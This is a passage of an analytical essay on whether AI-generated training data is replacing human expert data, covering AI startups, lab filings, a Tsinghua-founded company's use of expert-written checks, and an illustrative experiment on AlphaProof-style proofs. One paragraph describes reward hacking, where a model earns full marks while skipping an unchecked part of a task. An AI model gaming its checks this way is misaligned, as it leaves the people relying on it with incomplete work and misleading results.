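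- Mirendil raised $200 million in June at a valuation of about $1 billion. Its founder, Behnam Neyshabur, used to lead a team at Anthropic.
- Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI research executive Jerry Tworek, aims to be the most automated AI lab in the world.

These sums reflect investors' hopes, and investors are hedging by also funding Mercor, whose business depends on continued demand for human experts. Mercor raised slightly more than Recursive Superintelligence and has more than four times its valuation. Some of the money is for AI that does AI research, which may not involve tasks the AI sets itself.

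The large developers have similar ambitions. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the field's most important trend in the coming year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is also one of Mercor's main customers. A company that wants to stop depending on experts can still need them for its next model.

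Scale AI, which sells human data, responded to Silver and Sutton by saying that it saw both opportunities and challenges in the shift. The company has a commercial reason to dismiss the idea, so it is mildly interesting that it did not.

### AI-generated data that needs experts

The Huxiu article is mainly an interview with Chen Yongchao, a 27-year-old assistant professor at Tsinghua who founded 超衍智能 (Chaoyan Zhineng) in June 2026. In October the company released Apex-35B-V1.0, a model trained partly on AI-generated data. Chen would gain more than most people from showing that experts are no longer necessary, so the list of what the company still needs from them is worth taking seriously.

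The company doesn't do its own pretraining. It applies its methods in midtraining and post-training because Chen thinks open models may already have good enough pretraining. Like AZR, it therefore starts with a model already trained on human text. A considerable share of the data for these later stages is now AI-generated, but Chen says many steps still require people.

Experts in scientific fields set research tasks and decide what a good result would be, because the company's AI researchers don't know those fields well enough. The company then turns the experts' criteria into programs that check the model's work. According to Chen, this is difficult because leading experts are busy and may not want to take part, their know-how is hard to write down, and each field has its own specialist software. Chen thinks relying on experts to label everything would never work at scale, so the aim is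 to use as little of their time as possible and eventually have AI write the criteria too.

Chen says the model sometimes gets full marks after completing only 80% of a task, because the experts left a gap in the check. Suppose a chemist asks for a simulation with five parts and the checking program tests only four. A model that skips the fifth part gets the same reward as one that completes all five, so training may teach it to skip. A more capable model is likely to find more of these gaps, so the people who write the checks could have more work as models improve, at least for a while.

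According to the article's summary, the biggest bottlenecks are computing power and high-quality data. A young company with about 400 million yuan (under $60 million) has much less of both than Anthropic or OpenAI, so this is weak evidence about the largest labs. It does suggest that good data is still scarce even for a company founded to generate data with AI.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

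AlphaProof shows why it is hard to tell whether self-generated data replaces human data. The system used all 100,000 of its human proofs, but they made up only about 0.1% of all the proofs it used. Their share fell because the total grew, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the system hardly needed them.

Suppose a company has the same numbers of proofs and trains its model four times, with the same computing power each time. The scores here are invented, and the last two columns show two ways the experiment could turn out:

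| Human proofs | Generated proofs | Score if generated proofs replace human ones | Score if they only add to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 40% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 60% | 60% |
| 10,000 | None | 25% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 59% | 42% |

Only the last run distinguishes the two cases. The first two, which a company would most naturally publish, give the same scores in both. If the model scores 59% on the last run, the company could have left out 90,000 of its human proofs with almost no loss in score. If it scores 42%, the generated proofs still help, but they don't make up for the missing human ones, because the score is still far below the 60% that the model reaches with the full human set.

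The third run, which used only 10,000 human proofs, is a control. If it had scored 39%, the other 90,000 proofs would have been nearly useless even without generated data, so we couldn't credit the generated data with replacing them. A fifth run with no human proofs would show whether the system can start without any.

Few published experiments come close to this design. Yu and colleagues combined self-play with 5% of a human dataset, and self-play appears to have replaced human data for their larger model but not for their smaller one. Huang and colleagues added self-training before training on human-labelled problems. They used just as many human problems as before, so their gain came from supplementing human data rather than replacing it.

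The test is harder to apply to a whole company. If a lab needs 90% fewer human-written coding problems but spends the savings on lawyers and doctors, its bill from Mercor stays the same even though it has replaced most of its human data in coding. Part of the bill may also be for tests, which Mercor sells alongside training data. A lab would still need human-written tests to show whether a model trained entirely on self-set tasks had improved at anything people care about.

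Public documents don't show how much human data AI companies still use. Anthropic's filing is the most detailed financial account yet from a leading AI lab, but Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that it omits how much the company pays each of its three big cloud partners. Companies usually disclose even less about their mix of training data. Chen says that OpenAI and Anthropic use some self-improvement techniques in training, such as having AI write code and run experiments, but Chen runs a competitor and does not say how many of their training tasks are machine-written.

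Even an official figure could mislead. Chen is sceptical of claims that a process is 80% or 90% automated, because the percentage depends on whether one counts time or labour. Percentages for data have a similar problem. If a model writes 99% of the tasks and experts write the other 1% and all the checks, the company can accurately report that 99% of its tasks are machine-made. To show that it needs people less, it would have to report how many hours of expert work went into each model and how much worse the model would have been with half those hours.
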